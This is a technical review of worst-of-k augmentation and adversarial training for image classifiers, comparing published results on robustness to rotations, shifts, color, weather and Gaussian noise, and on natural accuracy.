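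Other searches have done better than 20 random draws. With the KL penalty, Yang and colleagues reached 78.9% using five steps of spatial PGD, compared with 77.5% for k = 20. Without a penalty, spatial PGD was slightly worse than worst-of-10. So 77.5% was not the limit for that network and penalty, even though the curve had flattened.

Barbany Mayor found something similar on MNIST when training with the evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the worst setting found so far. The program carries each image's worst setting over to the next epoch, so each search builds on the earlier ones, which worst-of-k can't do. The grid accuracies, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

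| Search during training | Tries per image per step | Grid accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 87.2% |
| Evolution strategy | 10 | 86.2% |
| Evolution strategy | 20 | 87.1% |
| Evolution strategy | 50 | 90.1% |

With 10 or 20 tries, the evolution strategy was no better than worst-of-10. With 50, it removed more than a fifth of the failures that worst-of-10 left. Some of that improvement may come from the larger number of tries, because Barbany Mayor didn't train with worst-of-50. The absolute numbers depend heavily on the network. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 network scored 97.3% on MNIST with the same limits on rotation and shift.

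Increasing the number of random draws from 10 to 775, the number of points in the grid, takes about 6.3 doublings. If each doubling added as much accuracy as the step from 10 to 20 draws did with logit pairing, CIFAR-10 accuracy would rise by 5.5 points, from 75.9% to about 81%. This rough extrapolation is optimistic because the gain per doubling was already falling, and the result would still be 9 points below the same network's accuracy on unmodified images. The extrapolation could be wrong if a thorough search finds narrow failures that 20 draws almost never reach.

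The missing experiment is much more practical than it was in 2019. A grid search in a run like Yang and colleagues' would need to score 4 billion CIFAR-10 images, which would take about 22 hours if a GPU can score 50,000 a second. An MNIST run as long as Barbany Mayor's would need only about a billion passes through a very small network. Searching over rotation alone would take less compute, because a step with a grid of 31 angles takes about 11 times the compute of an ordinary step, compared with 4 times for worst-of-10. Training at k = 1, 10, 50 and 200 as well would show the k at which robustness levels off.

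### Point clouds and vision transformers

Rotation is also a problem for networks that classify point clouds, which represent a solid object as a set of points in space. A rotation in three dimensions has three angles, so searching for the worst one is about as hard as it is for image rotations and shifts. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* trained PointNet, a standard point-cloud network, with random rotations on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 categories. Accuracy averaged 72.4% over a grid of 256 rotations, but was only 35.9% when an object had to be classified correctly at all of them. Random augmentation therefore leaves a large gap between average and worst-case accuracy here too. The study did not test worst-of-k on point clouds.

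*ART-Point* (2022) trained point-cloud networks on damaging rotations, which it found by gradient ascent on the three angles instead of random sampling. After this training, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 under the same kind of attack was 85.6%, compared with 55.6% after random augmentation. For DGCNN, a network that also uses the relations between neighboring points, the figures were 91.5% and 65.6%.

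These gains look much larger than those for images, but the attack is too weak to measure worst-case accuracy. After adversarial training, PointNet was slightly more accurate under attack (85.6%) than on random rotations (84.3%), as was DGCNN (91.5% against 90.5%), so the attack can't be finding the worst rotations. The gains on random rotations are more convincing, at 10 points for PointNet and 5 for DGCNN. A grid test would show how much worst-case accuracy improved.

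No one seems to have compared different values of k for vision transformers yet. These models use a positional encoding to represent where each patch belongs in the image. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) explains that this encoding makes it hard to build in exact consistency under rotation, so training is likely to matter.

Pretraining on a huge image collection doesn't remove sensitivity to rotation. *What DINO saw* (2026) used a linear classifier on DINOv2's features to label each region of an image. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.76 for upright images, and 0.46 when the images were rotated by 90 degrees and the features rotated back before scoring. However, 90 degrees is far beyond the usual 30-degree limit, and an average score doesn't show whether the model fails at isolated angles.

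Changing the architecture can make a model more robust to shifts. Michaeli and Soudry designed their modified transformer for shifts that wrap around, but it was still more robust than the ordinary transformers they compared it with on shifts that push part of the picture out of view, as a moving camera would. They did not change the search used in training, so how much a transformer would gain from ten draws instead of one remains unknown.

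## How robustness to color, weather and noise changes with k

In published tests of color and weather changes, training on the worst of ten draws instead of one has made little difference. In 50 comparisons from one research project, it changed accuracy by about a tenth of a point on average. But nearly all of these tests measure average accuracy under a change, which also barely moved for rotations, even where grid accuracy rose by 10 points. For random pixel noise, the gains over random augmentation are much larger, at 11 to 18 points of mathematically guaranteed accuracy.

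### Color changes with explicit formulas

A color change alters pixel values without moving any pixels, so it needs no interpolation and leaves no empty corners. Robey and colleagues give a formula for recoloring the background of an MNIST digit. The program draws three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and gives that color to every pixel with a value of 12 or less, leaving the digit white.

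Photographs need more general formulas. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests image models with four random color changes, each with one parameter.

| Change | Range of the parameter | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hue | −0.5 to 0.5 | Turns every color by this fraction of the full color circle |
| Saturation | 0.1 to 1.9 | Multiplies the strength of the colors, from nearly gray to vivid |
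| Contrast | 0.1 to 1.9 | Reduces or increases differences between light and dark |
| Brightness | 0.3 to 1.7 | Darkens or lightens the whole image |

The printed formulas for brightness and contrast need care. The paper gives brightness as I′ = I + b, where I is a pixel value, but adding at least 0.3 could never darken an image. The range makes sense only if b multiplies the pixel values. The formula for contrast, I′ = cI, is what most software uses for brightness. The usual formula for contrast is

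$$I' = c\,I + (1-c)\,\mu$$

where μ is the average gray level of the image. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1.9, a pixel at 0.7 rises to 0.88 and one at 0.3 falls to 0.12, so light and dark areas move apart.

The hue range covers the whole color circle, so it can turn red into blue. Changing a dog's color doesn't change the correct label, but color is part of a traffic sign's meaning, so signs need a narrower range.

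### Weather changes with learned generators

Robey and colleagues use a generator called MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation) to learn weather changes from examples. It needs two collections of images, such as street signs in clear weather and in snow. The images need no labels, and the same sign doesn't have to appear in both collections.

MUNIT splits each image into a content code, which describes the scene, and a style code, which describes the conditions. To add snow to a clear picture, it keeps the content code, draws a new style code at random, and decodes the two into a snowy image. During training, the generator learns to rebuild original images from their codes and to recover the codes from translated images. A second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that this network classifies as real.

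The style code provides the two or eight transformation parameters, and nobody decides in advance what each one controls. Robey plotted the output of a two-parameter brightness generator over a grid of settings, and the images became brighter from left to right. One of the two parameters seems to control most of the change in brightness, which makes damaging settings easier to find than one would expect from the number of parameters.

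With a learned generator, the "worst" draw can be no worse than the worst image the generator can produce. If the generator's snowy training images show only light snow, it may never produce heavy snow.

Robey and colleagues also chain two generators to combine changes such as brightness and fog. Their formula gives both generators the same random numbers, so the search can't pair every level of brightness with every density of fog. Drawing separate numbers for each generator would cover all the combinations but would double the number of parameters.

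### An experiment with five values of k

Robey and colleagues varied k on one task, which used SVHN house numbers. They trained a small convolutional network on labeled dark images, which a generator brightened, and tested it on real bright images. They compared worst-of-k with training on all k draws, and both methods also included the unmodified image in each update. These are the accuracies in percent.

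| Draws k | Worst-of-k | All k draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| 10 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| 20 | 83.2 | 80.3 |
| 50 | 82.5 | 79.7 |

The two methods are identical at k = 1, since each trains on one random draw and the unmodified image. So the half-point difference in that row must come from chance variation between runs. Worst-of-20 is 1.8 points better than the average of the two k = 1 results. This is probably a real gain, but the differences between 10, 20 and 50 draws are too small to show which is best.

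Models trained on all the draws became slightly less accurate as k grew, which is surprising because extra draws should only make the average gradient less noisy. The cause may be that the algorithm, as printed, adds up the losses on the k draws instead of averaging them, while counting the unmodified image only once. The unmodified image's share of the total weight therefore falls from 1/2 at k = 1 to 1/51 at k = 50.

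The absolute numbers are hard to trust because Robey and colleagues report 82.6% for worst-of-10 here but 70.9% in their main comparison, on a shift with the same name. They don't explain the difference, which is about six times the largest effect of k. They also report 30.5% for ordinary training in the main comparison, so nearly all of the improvement on this task comes from training on brightened images rather than from the choice of k.

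The flat curve might also come from choosing the worst whole batch, as Robey and colleagues' pseudocode does, instead of the worst draw for each image.

### One draw against ten in 50 tests

Robey's thesis compares one draw with ten on many more tasks. The next table groups all 50 comparisons and shows how often worst-of-10 had higher or lower accuracy.

| Tests | Number | Worst-of-10 higher | Equal | Worst-of-10 lower | Average change, points |
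| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Color, brightness, contrast and erased patches | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Similar changes with harder test images | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Generator trained on a different dataset | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −0.3 |
| Weather and other conditions on street signs | 20 | 14 | 2 | 4 | +0.2 |
| Four network designs on one task | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.0 |
| All | 50 | 23 | 8 | 19 | −0.1 |

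The two results are within two points of each other in 48 of the 50 tests. In the other two, both contrast tests on SVHN, worst-of-10 is 2.1 and 2.5 points worse.

Robey concludes that a larger k slightly lowers accuracy, while the 2020 paper reports a slight rise in its experiment with five values of k. Taken together, the 50 tests support neither conclusion. Worst-of-10 did better in most of the weather tests, but those tests include each trained network at four levels of severity. The 20 results therefore compare only five pairs of training methods, and worst-of-10 was generally ahead in four of them.

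In some tests, a single random draw is enough. In one MNIST experiment, every 0 in the training set had a red background and every other digit a blue one. When all the test digits had red backgrounds, an ordinary network scored 9.8%. Zeros make up exactly 9.8% of the MNIST test set, so the network was almost certainly labeling every red image as a 0. Training with random background colors raised accuracy to 97.5%, and worst-of-10 scored 97.4%.

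In other tests, the ten draws are probably almost the same. For example, removing the color from a photograph gives essentially one gray version. Increasing k can help only if some draws are harder for the network than others.

These accuracies also seem to be the best that each network reached during training. For example, Robey's table gives 87.8% for ordinary training on MNIST with random background colors, but the plot's caption describes a drop below 70%. Choosing the best point by test accuracy makes every method look better, especially one whose accuracy declines later in training.

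### Choosing the worst draw or using them all

The accuracies below, in percent, compare worst-of-10 with training on all the draws. The background-color results come from Robey's thesis, where the "all draws" method uses five draws. The weather results come from the 2020 paper, where it uses three.

| Test | Ordinary training | Worst-of-10 | All draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background color, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 69.3 | 80.1 | 79.1 |
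| Background color, digits (QMNIST) | 87.0 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Background color, letters (EMNIST) | 63.5 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Background color, Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 47.9 | 89.3 | 88.2 |
| Background color, postal digits (USPS) | 89.8 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| Snow on street signs | 52.0 | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Haze on street signs | 57.2 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| Rain on street signs | 62.6 | 75.2 | 73.7 |

Worst-of-10 does better in seven of the eight tests, usually by about a point or less. Both methods do far better than ordinary training, so having a suitable transformation matters much more than how training uses the draws.

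The 2020 paper also compares methods for background color, but its columns are probably mislabeled. Its five worst-of-k figures are identical to the thesis's figures for k = 1, and its five figures for training on all draws are identical to the thesis's figures for worst-of-10. The thesis lists all three methods separately, so its labels are more likely to be right.

### Weather more severe than in training

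CURE-TSR, a collection of street-sign images, grades each kind of weather from level 0 (none) to level 5 (most severe). Robey and colleagues trained a generator to turn level 0 images into level 2 images, and used it for worst-of-10 training on labeled level 0 images. They then tested the trained network on levels 3 to 5. The comparison network had ordinary training on labeled images from both level 0 and level 2, so it had more labeled data.

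At level 5, worst-of-10 scored 70.7% on snow, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training. The scores were 74.8% and 66.9% on rain, and 70.1% and 47.5% on haze. At level 3, its lead on snow was only 1.5 points, so the method helped most when conditions were much worse than in training.

However, the haze baseline looks too low. It scored 55.2% at level 3 after training on level 2 images, while a network with ordinary training in Robey's thesis scored 78.8% at the same level after training on nothing harsher than level 1. Harsher training images should have helped the baseline, so the 23-point gain on haze at level 5 is probably exaggerated.

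This experiment also can't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the worst draw, because it doesn't include a comparison with random augmentation using the same generator. The thesis includes that comparison, with generators and classifiers trained on levels 0 and 1. These are the accuracies at level 5, in percent.

| Condition | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Worst-of-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
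| Snow | 52.8 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Haze | 51.2 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| Rain | 80.4 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| Shadow | 76.4 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Loss of color | 69.5 | 80.3 | 80.6 |

The whole 15.6-point gain on snow comes from the generator, and choosing the worst of ten draws adds nothing. Haze is the only condition where choosing the worst draw adds more than a point.

Robey and colleagues also tested ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark that applies artificial snow, fog and other damage to ImageNet pictures. Those results don't test worst-of-k, because the models were trained on all three draws rather than only the worst one. With a ResNet-50 and 50 of the ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 31.1% on snow, from 8.7% to 24.6% on fog and from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightness. They trained each generator on ten other classes, so it learned the effect of the weather without seeing the objects it would later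 be applied to.

The paper's comparison with AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of standard image changes, is less convincing. AugMix scored about 1% on snow, contrast and brightness, below the 2% expected from random guessing among 50 classes, so something probably went wrong in those tests. On fog, where AugMix worked normally, it scored 29.1% and beat the generator.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

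The main limitation of the color and weather experiments is that they test each image under one condition, such as a sign in one snowfall, instead of under every kind of snow in the transformation set.

In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, k had almost as little effect on average accuracy under rotation as it does for color, but increasing k substantially improved worst-case accuracy. A larger k could therefore also substantially improve worst-case accuracy for color, even though average accuracy stays flat.

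A worst-case color test can take little compute. For MNIST backgrounds, nine levels each of red, green and blue make 729 colors, slightly fewer than the 775 points in the usual grid for rotations and shifts. For photographs, nine settings each of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness make 6,561 combinations, which is practical for a subset of the test images. Trying every setting on a grid instead of drawing settings at random could turn the color changes in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* into a worst-case test.

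### Random search over sequences of operations

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, came closer to a worst-case test. They combined ten common image operations, including changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness and the strength of each primary color. Counting each strength setting as a separate operation gives 211 operations, so there are 211³, or about 9.4 million, ways to apply three in a row and about 420 billion ways to apply five.

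The search looks for the single sequence that most lowers accuracy across a whole set of images. In training, the program tries 100 random sequences on the same sample of training images and adds the one with the lowest accuracy to a list. The list starts with only "no change", and each update applies a sequence chosen from it at random. On MNIST, the program runs a new search after every 10,000 updates, for a total of 100 searches.

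A search over 100 random sequences has a 63% chance of including at least one of the most damaging 1%. Because the program keeps what it finds, a rare but damaging sequence can affect the rest of training. Ordinary worst-of-k discards the worst draw after one update.

Searching only occasionally also takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, Volpi and Murino ran 100 searches, each testing 100 sequences on 2,000 images, for a total of 20 million forward passes. They trained for five epochs after each search, or 25 million training images in total. If a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass, the searches added about 27% to the compute for this part of training, while worst-of-10 would have added about 300%.

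The table compares this method with ordinary training and with random augmentation that draws from all possible sequences. "Worst sequence found" means the most damaging of 500 to 10,000 random sequences, applied to every test image. The other rows give accuracy on a dataset the networks were not trained on. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training data and test | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Random search |
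| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, worst sequence found | 16.0 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| MNIST, tested on SVHN | 36.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| MNIST, tested on synthetic digits | 47.7 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| MNIST, tested on digits over photographs | 59.0 | 75.1 | 81.5 |
| MNIST, tested on USPS | 81.2 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, worst sequence found | 72.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL-10 photographs | 46.6 | 50.3 | 52.6 |
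| CamVid street scenes, worst sequence found | 45.8 | 81.2 | 82.5 |

Random search beat random augmentation by 6 to 8 points on SVHN and on digits over photographs, where the colors are very different from MNIST's white on black. It made no difference on USPS, whose digits differ from MNIST's mainly in shape. This suggests that the search made the network more robust to color changes, and that the gains don't come simply from better training in general.

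The CIFAR-10 comparison is weaker evidence than the MNIST one. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with random search had at least 500 epochs, while those trained with random augmentation had 200. The half-point lead on the worst sequence is also smaller than the variation between runs. On MNIST, all the methods had a million updates.

Volpi and Murino always used 100 sequences per random search in training, so their results don't show how robustness changes with k. Their test also doesn't measure the worst case for each image, because it applies the same sequence to every image. An image classified correctly under the worst sequence overall may be misclassified under another. They could have used the same forward passes to compute a stricter measure, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every sequence tried.

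Long sequences can also damage an image so much that its label no longer applies. Volpi and Murino tested a face detector that found 87.8% of faces in unmodified pictures. The worst three-operation sequence found by random search reduced this to 78.9%, and the worst five-operation sequence reduced it to 51.6%. They noticed that the detector tended to fail when features such as the nose were no longer clearly visible, so some of these failures may be reasonable, and training on such images could do harm.

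### Gaussian noise and certified accuracy

The clearest benefit from choosing the worst draw appeared in an experiment with Gaussian noise. Gong and colleagues used their worst-of-m method, MaxUp, to train CIFAR-10 networks for randomized smoothing, a technique that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied to image classifiers in 2019. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy, and returns the most common label.

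Smoothing provides a guarantee against small changes to the image. Suppose that the network gives the correct label to a share q of all noisy copies, where the noise has standard deviation σ and q is above one half. Then no change to the pixels can alter the smoothed classifier's answer if its length is less than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, the network must label 84% of noisy copies correctly for a guarantee up to radius 0.25, and 97.7% for a guarantee up to radius 0.5. The software uses a cautious lower bound on q, estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

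Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee up to a given radius. It therefore depends on the failing share under random noise, which must be below 16% in the first example and below 2.3% in the second. These are the results, in percent, for training on one random noisy copy and for MaxUp.

| Radius | Random noise | MaxUp |
| --- | --- | --- |
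| 0.25 | 60 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 57 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 31 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 22 |
| 2.75 | 4 | 15 |

MaxUp also matched or slightly beat a method that finds damaging changes with gradients, by up to 3 points at the larger radii.

Random draws work well here even though random noise is a poor way to find damaging pixel changes. The small-noise calculation behind Gong and colleagues' theorem suggests a reason. The worst of m noisy copies is the one whose noise points furthest in the direction that raises the loss, while its noise in all other directions is still random. Training on that copy is therefore much like moving the image a short distance in that direction and then adding noise.

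That is very close to the case the guarantee must cover, a harmful change followed by random noise. The distances are also similar. With σ = 0.25, the worst of five copies moves the image an average of about 0.29 in the harmful direction, slightly more than the smallest radius in the table. This explanation is approximate, because real noise may be too large for the calculation to be accurate.

The experiment doesn't show how many copies are needed. Gong and colleagues trained 20 networks, one for each combination of 5, 25, 50, 100 or 150 copies and four noise levels. For each radius they reported the best result, without saying how many copies that network used. Picking the best of 20 results raises the scores a little, but it is unlikely to explain gains of 11 to 18 points.

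The missing number matters because it determines how much compute training takes. A training step with five copies takes two to three times the compute of an ordinary step, and one with 150 copies takes about 51 times. According to the theorem, 150 copies would put only slightly more than twice as much pressure on the network as five. If five copies gave most of the improvement, the method would need relatively little compute. Publishing the results separately for each number of copies would show whether they do.

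## Effects on unmodified images and on pixel-level attacks

Worst-of-10 training on rotations and shifts has little effect on natural accuracy. Random augmentation takes less compute but usually lowers natural accuracy more, as the table shows (figures in percent).

| Dataset | Study | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Worst-of-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Engstrom and colleagues | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
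| CIFAR-10 | Engstrom and colleagues | 92.6 | 90.0 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet | Engstrom and colleagues | 76.0 | 66.0 | 76.1 |
| SVHN | Yang and colleagues | 95.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yang and colleagues | 92.1 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yang and colleagues | 70.2 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* | 94.6 | 95.1 | 95.0 |

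With the larger network, neither method lowered natural accuracy. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) also used a large network on CIFAR-10, and worst-of-10 with a consistency penalty raised its natural accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5%. A small network may lack the capacity to learn the transformed images without getting slightly worse on upright ones. But the larger network in the table also trained for about twice as many epochs as Yang and colleagues' networks, so the longer training may explain the difference instead.

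More draws don't seem to do harm. These are natural accuracies on CIFAR-10 for Yang and colleagues' networks with a consistency penalty, in percent. (The k = 1 figure for logit pairing comes from their fuller table, because of the copying error in their comparison of k.)

| Penalty | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL | 89.3 | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| Logit pairing | 88.8 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
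| Logit pairing, unmodified images also in the loss | 89.4 | 91.1 | 90.7 |

Going from one draw to ten adds 1.4 to 1.7 points, and going from ten to twenty has no consistent effect.

### The ten-point drop on ImageNet

Engstrom and colleagues don't explain why random augmentation reduced natural accuracy on ImageNet from 76.0% to 66.0%, so any explanation is a conjecture. The drop probably wasn't due to an unlucky run, because random augmentation also lowered natural accuracy in their black-canvas experiment, from 73.6% to 64.6%.

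Losing the usual random cropping could account for about half of the drop, since a network with ordinary training but no cropping scored 70.8%.

Another possibility is that an upright image is unusual input for a network trained almost entirely on rotated ones, which would also explain the augmented network's higher accuracy on randomly transformed images. Black corners can't be the main difference between rotated and upright images, because on the canvas even the unmodified images have black borders. Engstrom and colleagues also tried voting, which applies several small random transformations to a test image and returns the most common label. Voting raised the augmented network's natural accuracy from 66.0% to 72.4% but lowered the ordinary network's from 76.0% to 73.2%.

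Neither explanation accounts for the worst-of-10 network, which also trained on rotated copies and still reached 76.1%. As with grid accuracy, the CIFAR-10 results are more reliable. In the two CIFAR-10 studies with smaller networks, worst-of-10 is 1.3 to 1.8 points more accurate than random augmentation on unmodified images.

### Why robustness need not reduce natural accuracy

Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss also has the lowest possible natural loss. They group images into sets, each containing the versions of one picture that occur in the data, such as a house number at several tilts. The main assumption is that every image in a set has the same correct label, or the same probability of each label if the picture is ambiguous.

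The proof takes the classifier with the lowest natural loss and makes its outputs consistent without raising that loss. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% when a picture is upright and 60% when the picture is tilted, using the upright output for both can only lower the loss, because the label is the same. Doing this for every set of transformed images produces a classifier f* that gives one output per set and still has the lowest natural loss.

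Now let f_rob be any classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. Then

$$L_{\text{nat}}(f_{\text{rob}})\ \le\ L_{\text{worst}}(f_{\text{rob}})\ \le\ L_{\text{worst}}(f^*)\ =\ L_{\text{nat}}(f^*)$$

The natural loss of f_rob is no higher than its worst-case loss, because the loss on an image can't exceed the worst loss in its set. Its worst-case loss is no higher than that of f*, because f_rob minimizes worst-case loss. The worst-case loss of f* equals its natural loss, because f* gives the same output throughout each set. The natural loss of f_rob is therefore no higher than that of f*, which is the lowest possible.

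The argument assumes that the model class contains f*, that training finds the true minimum, and that losses are averaged over the whole population of images, which amounts to having infinite training data.

Yang and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If every version of a picture occurs in the data, and different outputs always have different losses, then any classifier with the lowest natural loss must give the same output for every version of a picture. Learning to handle tilts should then help ordinary accuracy.

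SVHN is a good test of whether worst-of-k training can improve accuracy on unmodified images, because photographed house numbers vary in tilt and rotating them by up to 30 degrees doesn't change their labels. Worst-of-10 raised this accuracy from 95.5% to 96.0%, a gain of more than three standard errors. Random augmentation with a consistency penalty did slightly better, at 96.1% to 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, the same combination reached 87.8% to 89.5%, compared with 92.1% for ordinary training.

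These results fit the theorem only partly. The same reasoning implies that random augmentation shouldn't reduce natural accuracy either, but without a penalty term it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on SVHN. Real training has limited data and doesn't reach the true minimum.

#### When the range is too wide

The digits 6 and 9 show how natural accuracy can fall when a set contains images with different labels. If the allowed rotations cover the full circle, an upright 6 and an upright 9 of matching shape belong to the same set. A classifier that must give one output for the whole set can do no better than assign each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If all ten digits are equally common, it gets half of the 6s and 9s wrong, so its natural accuracy can't exceed 90%. Without that requirement, a classifier could tell the two digits apart by their orientation.

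Even a range of 30 degrees can cause this problem if the data include digits at every tilt. If rotations within 30 degrees of each image must share its label, an upright 6 must have the same label as a 6 at 30 degrees, which must have the same label as a 6 at 60 degrees, and so on, reaching a 9 in six steps. The theorem avoids this by assuming that each image belongs to only one set. Worst-of-k training searches up to 30 degrees around every image, so its sets can overlap, and its objective differs slightly from the one in the theorem.

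#### When data are limited

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows that augmentation can raise ordinary error even when all the added labels are correct. Its simplest example is a linear model with three inputs, fitted by choosing the smallest weights that match the training data. Suppose the true weights on the first two inputs are 1 and 0. The only training point, (0, 0, 1), does not constrain these two weights, so the fit sets both to zero.

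After we add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1, the smallest weights that match it are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is wrong by 0.5. If the second input's variance is more than three times the first's, the average error on new data goes up.

More data makes such errors less likely. On CIFAR-10, the paper finds that adversarial training against pixel changes lowers natural accuracy less as the number of labeled images grows. Unlabeled images can help too. Natural accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.8% when worst-of-10 training also used 500,000 extra images labeled by an ordinary network.

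### Mixing unmodified images into the loss

Training on the unmodified image along with the worst copy is a direct way to protect natural accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared this mixture with ordinary worst-of-10. The table gives both accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Natural, worst copy only | Natural, mixed | Grid, worst copy only | Grid, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 96.0 | 96.6 | 90.4 | 88.8 |
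| CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.2 | 35.9 |

The mixture gives higher natural accuracy than ordinary training on all three datasets. Grid accuracy falls by 1.5 to 3 points but stays well above that of random augmentation. On CIFAR-100, mixing raises natural accuracy by 4.2 points and lowers grid accuracy by 2.3 points. Mixing is a good choice when most images in use will be upright.

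At c = 2, a step with the mixture takes 5.3 times the compute of an ordinary step, compared with 4.3 times for worst-of-10 alone, because each update covers two images.

Mixing unmodified images into the loss matters less when training includes a consistency penalty. For logit pairing with ten draws on CIFAR-10, mixing raised natural accuracy from 90.1% to 91.1% and left grid accuracy at 75.9%. The effect may be small because the penalty already ties the output on the transformed copy to the output on the unmodified image. However, natural accuracy falls as the penalty's strength increases.

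### Using the worst copy to improve ordinary accuracy

The main purpose of MaxUp is to raise accuracy on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Gong and colleagues combined it with Cutout, which blanks out a randomly placed square of each training image. The table shows natural accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100 for different numbers of copies m, averaged over five runs.

| Copies m | ResNet-110 | WideResNet-28-10 (larger) |
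| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73.6 | 81.6 |
| 4 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 75.2 | 82.5 |
| 20 | 74.4 | 82.4 |

The reported variation is about 0.1 to 0.3 points, so four and ten copies are equally good for the smaller network, and ten and twenty are equally good for the larger one. The smaller network's fall from 75.3% to 74.4% is probably real. Gong and colleagues recommend many copies for large models and few for small ones.

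Gong and colleagues don't test why too many copies hurt a small network. Their theorem for Gaussian noise suggests one reason, since the penalty on sensitivity grows with the number of copies, m. A penalty that stops a large network from memorizing its training images may stop a small one from fitting them at all. Consistent with this, they used only two copies for language models because other techniques already regularized those models heavily.

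A second possible reason is that some copies are too damaged to be useful. If Cutout hides the important part of an object in 5% of copies, and those copies have the highest losses, the program trains on a damaged copy in 19% of updates when it chooses from four copies and 64% when it chooses from twenty. A large network could memorize these images without losing much accuracy on others, while a small one would have less capacity to do so. Measuring accuracy on undamaged training images for each number of copies, m, would help test this explanation. If the small network's accuracy falls as m grows, it is failing to fit the data.

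On CIFAR-10, MaxUp raised the accuracy of three networks by 0.3 to 0.6 points. On ImageNet, with four CutMix copies of each image, it raised the accuracy of seven networks by 0.2 to 0.5 points, including a rise from 78.6% to 78.9% for ResNet-50. The 78.6% baseline appears to be a previously published result, so some of the 0.3-point gain may come from the 20 extra epochs of fine-tuning.

MaxUp may also help explain why worst-of-10 usually beats random augmentation on unmodified images. In both methods, training on the hardest of several copies of an image seems to reduce overfitting, even when the test images are not transformed.

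### Robustness to pixel-level attacks

Robustness to rotations and shifts gives no protection against an attacker who makes tiny changes to individual pixels. Rowe and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against both kinds of attack. Their pixel attack uses gradients and may change each value by about 3% of the brightness range. Their grid of rotations and shifts has 300 points instead of 775. The combined attack finds the worst rotation and shift, then changes the pixels of the transformed image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

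| Training | Natural | Grid | Pixel attack | Combined attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.7 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst-of-10 with a KL penalty | 94.9 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel changes | 84.9 | 18.5 | 56.6 | 4.5 |
| The worse of the two for each image | 84.7 | 77.4 | 54.8 | 20.4 |
| Rotation, pixel change or both, chosen at random | 83.7 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 40.2 |

Worst-of-10 training left the network completely vulnerable to pixel attacks, and pixel training slightly lowered accuracy on the grid. Training on the worse of the two attacks for each image gave most of both kinds of robustness. Compared with pixel training alone, it raised grid accuracy by 59 points and lowered accuracy under the pixel attack by 1.8 points and natural accuracy by only 0.2 points. The fall in natural accuracy from about 94% to 85% comes from the pixel training. Training with both attacks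 took about 50 hours on one GPU, compared with 35 for pixel training alone.

That network was still weak against the combined attack. The network trained with the random mixture in the last row was nearly twice as accurate against it, because a third of its training images had both kinds of change at once.

#### Independence or a trade-off

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to pixel-level attacks and robustness to image transformations as largely "orthogonal", meaning that improving one does little to improve the other. Training against pixel-level attacks raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 2.8% to 6.0%. They also found that combining the two kinds of attack lowers accuracy by roughly the sum of what each does alone.

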